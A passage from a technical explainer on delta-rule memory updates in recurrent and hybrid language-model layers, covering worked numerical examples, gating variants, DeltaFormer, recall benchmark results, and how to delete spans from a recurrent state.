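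The additive memory returns the sum of the two values, which is not enough to recover either one. With $\beta=0.5$, the delta rule would return 15, halfway between them.

The result is less tidy when keys overlap. Start again from (12, 0), but let the 18 belong to a different fact with the key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1:

1. The memory returns $12\times0.6=7.2$ for the new key, although it holds nothing about the new fact.
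2. The difference is $18-7.2=10.8$.
3. The layer adds $10.8\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(6.48,\,8.64)$, which makes the memory (18.48, 8.64).

The new key now returns 18, as it should, but the old key returns 18.48 instead of 12. In general, a write changes what another key $k_i$ returns by

$$\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,(k_t\cdot k_i)$$

Erasing is therefore selective only if the keys of different facts are at or near right angles. The additive memory does worse, returning 22.8 for the old key and 25.2 for the new one.

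The memory can hold both facts, since the row (12, 13.5) returns 12 and 18 exactly. The delta rule would approach that row if the text alternated between the two facts repeatedly, but a log usually gives each reading only once. A model has to learn keys that match for two readings of the same thing and are well separated otherwise. If a nurse's correction is worded so differently that its key only partly matches the original reading's key, part of the old reading can remain.

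### From one gate to several

Rearranging the delta rule separates what it removes from what it adds, which makes it easier to compare with its successors. The table omits the time index from the gates, keys and values.

| Layer | Update | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1}(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | Subtracts the value now stored at the key |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha S_{t-1}(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | One forget gate $\alpha$ for the whole matrix |
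| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_{t-1}D(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | A forget gate for each key component, on the diagonal of $D$ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | $S_{t-1}D(I-(b\odot k)k^{\top})+(w\odot v)k^{\top}$ | Separate gates for erasing ($b$) and writing ($w$) |
| Erase-then-Delta | $S_{t-1}D(I-\gamma ee^{\top})(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$ | A separate place to erase, $e$ |

DeltaNet removes old content only when it writes to an overlapping key, so a fact stays and takes up space if the text never returns to it. Gated DeltaNet can fade the whole memory, for instance when the topic changes. Kimi Delta Attention can fade the memory faster for some components of the key than for others.

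In the first three layers, $\beta$ controls both erasing and writing. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gives each operation its own gate. Suppose the memory holds 12 at the key (1, 0) and 18 arrives for the same key. Setting both gates to 1 gives 18. An erase gate of 0 and a write gate of 1 give 30, as in the additive memory. An erase gate of 1 and a write gate of 0 leave 0, which is the correct result when a reading has been withdrawn.

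Gated DeltaNet-2 still erases around the key it is writing to. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, learned address $e$ where the layer can erase. Suppose 12 is stored at (1, 0), and the sentence that makes it obsolete writes 18 at (0, 1). The delta rule leaves both values in the memory, (12, 18). With $e=(1,0)$ and $\gamma=1$, the layer clears the 12 before writing the 18 and ends with (0, 18). The order matters because erasing after the write could remove part of the new value. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) similarly adjusts the erase direction, by a component at right angles to the key.

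Other designs try to protect stored values from nearby writes. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that corrects only the link between one key and one value, so another stored pair changes only if both its key and its value overlap with the new pair. This makes it harder to replace a value. If the vectors for 120 and 125 are at right angles, writing 125 under the same key doesn't remove 120, and a query returns the sum of the two vectors. The layer's forget gate would have to weaken the old value.

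These layers can train in chunks even though each delta-rule write depends on the previous one. Within a chunk, the corrections form a triangular system of equations, which a GPU can solve quickly and which gives the same result as writing the pairs one at a time. In the speed test by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, training throughput for Gated DeltaNet-2 fell only from 38,000 to 36,100 tokens per second as texts grew longer, while the Transformer's dropped sharply.

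### What the rules gain on recall tests

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained these layers under the same conditions, in models with 1.3 billion parameters and memories of equal size. The table shows accuracy on texts of about 2,000 tokens, half the training length. In the second column, the model has to find one of several labelled values. The last column gives the average accuracy across six sets of questions about real documents. Mamba-2 has a forget gate but writes to its memory only by adding.

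| Model | Long identifier in essays | One of several labels | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 39% | 21% | 27% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 54% | 37% | 28% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 63% | 44% | 29% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 90% | 51% | 30% |
| Transformer | 95% | 67% | 38% |

Each design change helped, but much less on real documents than on artificial tests. The models' ranking also varies. At 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet found 61 percent of the identifiers, compared with 26 percent for Kimi Delta Attention and 32 percent for Gated DeltaNet-2.

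To separate the effect of the delta rule from that of the extra gates, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a version of Gated DeltaNet-2 with the same parameter count and memory size, but without subtracting the old value before writing. This hurt recall but had little effect on average text prediction. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 15.9 to 16.3, while accuracy on identifiers fell from 90 to 72 percent, and accuracy with several labels at 4,000 tokens fell from 38 to 31 percent.

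Each fact appears only once in these tests, however, so they can't show whether a model returns 125 after reading 120 and then 125. They do show that the delta rule reduces the noise from overlapping keys, which is useful even if nothing in the text changes. The small models that Ghriss and Chakraborty trained come closer to testing overwriting, since each label had an old and a new value, and there the delta rule made a clear difference.

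Erasing old content more thoroughly can also reduce recall of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether older values could still be read back with their original keys, and Kimi Delta Attention did better than Erase-then-Delta. This is expected, since Erase-then-Delta erases more, and it is a fault only if the old values are needed later. In heads that otherwise forgot very little, Erase-then-Delta's separate erase step did 69 percent of the gates' total clearing, so the model evidently used it where old content would have remained.

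### DeltaFormer: the delta rule in softmax attention

Zhong and colleagues combined the delta rule with the sharper recall of softmax attention. Their DeltaFormer keeps an entry for every token but stores a corrected value $u_t$ in place of $v_t$. In a simple form, it computes

$$u_t=v_t-\sum_{i<t}\kappa_1(k_i,k_t)\,u_i,\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\kappa_2(k_i,q_t)\,u_i$$

The functions $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure similarity, one for writing and one for reading. If both are plain dot products, the result is the same as DeltaNet's.

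Suppose the values 12 and then 18 arrive under the same key, and both functions give 1 for a match. The layer stores 12 and then $18-12=6$, and a query adds the two entries to get 18. If the value then changes to 15, the third entry is $15-18=-3$. The cache is still write-once because the layer cancels an old value by adding a new entry, leaving the earlier entries unchanged.

Dropping entries is therefore risky. If a program evicts the 12 from the example to save memory, the remaining entries return 3, a number that never appeared in the text. In an ordinary cache, evicting an outdated value only gives the current one more weight.

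The benefit is greater expressive power. Zhong and colleagues prove that DeltaFormer can track five or more objects through any series of swaps, which an ordinary Transformer of fixed depth can't do for every length if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In their experiment with five objects and 16 steps, a one-layer DeltaFormer reached 100 percent accuracy with a suitable $\kappa_1$. The ordinary Transformer did worse, and adding layers didn't help.

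The delta rule can exchange two values because erasing can go further than removal. With $\beta=2$, the layer subtracts twice what the memory returns, which turns it into its negative. Take the memory (12, 18), a new value of 0 and a key of about (0.71, −0.71):

1. The memory returns $12\times0.71-18\times0.71$, or about −4.24.
2. The layer subtracts $2\times(-4.24)\times(0.71,\,-0.71)$, which is about (−6, 6).
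3. The memory becomes (18, 12).

The two values have now traded places, and this works whatever the values are. Hartl and colleagues identify this range of $\beta$, between 1 and 2, as the idea behind state tracking in delta-rule models. It helps explain why, in tests by Siems and colleagues, some recurrent models learned program traces with swaps on which Transformers failed. In Gated DeltaNet-2, raising the erase gate's limit from 1 to 2 brought no consistent gain, but the benchmarks didn't require the model to follow swaps.

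In exchange for its extra power, DeltaFormer needs a cache that grows with every token, and it must compare each new key with all the earlier keys before it can write. In training, each $u_t$ depends on all the previous ones, so a text of $T$ tokens takes on the order of $T$ sequential steps, whereas ordinary attention can process all the tokens at once. Working in chunks of $C$ tokens reduces the number of sequential steps to about $T/C$.

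Errors in the corrected values can also accumulate, so the choice of $\kappa_1$ matters a great deal. In a harder test with 128 to 512 objects and keys of 128 numbers, the plain dot product got much worse as the number of objects grew, because at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. A rounded dot product, which can treat small overlaps as zero, avoided much of this problem. Zhong and colleagues set the keys and values for this test in advance, so the model only had to learn to read them. The model also learned much faster when training began with 32 swaps and worked up to 256.

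### Choosing which cache entries to revise

Anokhin, Yasafova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* that softmax attention can also read from a cache whose entries change. The cache is write-once because parallel training requires it. If later tokens could revise earlier entries, the model couldn't compute all positions of a training text at once, because each position would have to wait for the revisions before it.

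Their model gives up parallel training and keeps a fixed number of cache slots, which all its layers share. Each layer contains 8 or 16 parallel units, and every unit writes as follows:

1. It compares its query with the keys of all the slots and picks the best match.
2. It adds a new key and value to that slot, scaled by a learned gate.
3. If several units pick the same slot, the model combines their contributions.
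4. The model rescales the slot so that its numbers don't keep growing.

The layer therefore learns where to write but doesn't subtract the old value first. If a slot holds the vector for 120 and the layer writes the vector for 125 to it, the slot then contains a blend of the two. The old vector's share shrinks with further writes.

Anokhin, Yasafova and colleagues compared this with a recurrent Transformer that always replaces the oldest entry. With up to 128 slots, choosing which slot to overwrite gave better predictions on web text, but the advantage shrank as the memory grew. On a test of recalling values by label, the new model needed no more passes through the training data to reach 99 percent accuracy than the comparison models, which included Transformers that could see the full text.

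With 128 slots, the model could find a hidden fact in texts several times that long, while always replacing the oldest entry failed at those lengths. The model's accuracy fell close to zero by 1,536 to 2,048 tokens. The models tested had only one or two layers and trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so larger ones might handle longer texts.

### Why released models keep some full attention

Two released model families use delta-rule layers on a large scale. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses Kimi Delta Attention. Both usually place one full-attention layer after every three delta-rule layers, which Li, Zhang and colleagues describe as the common configuration.

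The full-attention layers are included for exact recall, which is limited in a fixed-size state. Lin and colleagues measured how well models predicted each successive token of a long text. The recurrent models' predictions improved little after about 5,000 tokens and levelled off after 10,000, while the Transformer's kept improving throughout the training length.

Adding windows of recent text takes fewer resources, but the windows don't reach older text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a version of Gated DeltaNet-2 with windows of 2,000 tokens. It averaged 42 percent on questions about real documents, compared with 30 percent without the windows and 38 percent for the Transformer. But those documents had at most 2,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how well the model recalls text outside the window.

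A number hidden in repeated filler shows what happens beyond the window:

| Length of text | Gated DeltaNet-2 alone | With windows of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 4,000 tokens | 100% | 55% |
| 8,000 tokens | 98% | 27% |

The scores in the last column are close to the share of the text that the window covers. Apparently the model had learned to find such facts with the window and made little use of its recurrent memory for them. The windows did help with long identifiers at 4,000 tokens, where accuracy rose from 32 to 56 percent. Adding windows to a recurrent model doesn't remove the need to test its recall of facts well outside them.

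In larger hybrids, the update rule affects general quality even though the models include full attention. Hatamizadeh and colleagues changed only the recurrent layers in models with 31.6 billion parameters. The average score on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense was 60.1 percent with Mamba-2, 61.3 with Kimi Delta Attention and 62.7 with Gated DeltaNet-2. Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in three-to-one hybrids with 25 billion parameters. Erase-then-Delta averaged 49.4 percent and Kimi Delta Attention 48.3, but after further training on longer texts the scores were nearly equal, at 58.5 and 58.3.

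None of these averages measures how well a model handles a changed fact. A model can score higher because it calculates better or recalls unchanged facts more accurately. Better overwriting in the recurrent layers may also not be enough, because a hybrid's full-attention layers still hold every outdated value and the model can draw on those values at any time. In the deletion tests by Zhou and colleagues, the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B still did better on current facts after the old records were deleted and the cache was rebuilt. Measuring what the overwriting contributes would require a test with many updates per label on hybrids that differ only in their recurrent layers.

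### Deleting a span from a recurrent state

A memory that can overwrite its contents doesn't make it easier to delete text later. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that in Qwen3.5, the full-attention layers index their cache by token position, while the matrix in a Gated DeltaNet layer only summarizes all past updates. A program can remove a deleted span's rows from the cache, but the matrix has no rows that belong to that span. The Gated DeltaNet layers also keep a short history of recent input, which affects both what they read and what they write next.

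In the example with overlapping keys, the memory ended as (18.48, 8.64) after reading 12 and then 18. A memory that had never read the 12 would hold (10.8, 14.4). The 12 affects both numbers, and nobody could identify its effect without knowing what the memory held before. If both values had used the same key with $\beta=1$, the memory would end as (18, 0) whether or not it had read the 12. If the 18 then turned out to be the mistake, deleting its sentence should bring back the 12, but this matrix would no longer contain it.

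To delete a span exactly, a program needs a copy of the state from before it. The program restores that copy and reprocesses the text after the span, which takes as much computation as recomputing the suffix in a Transformer. Without a copy, it has to start from the beginning of the text. Copies are small, because a 128 by 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers takes 32 KB per head at any length of text. The program can save one before each passage it may have to remove, such as a retrieved document or a tool result.
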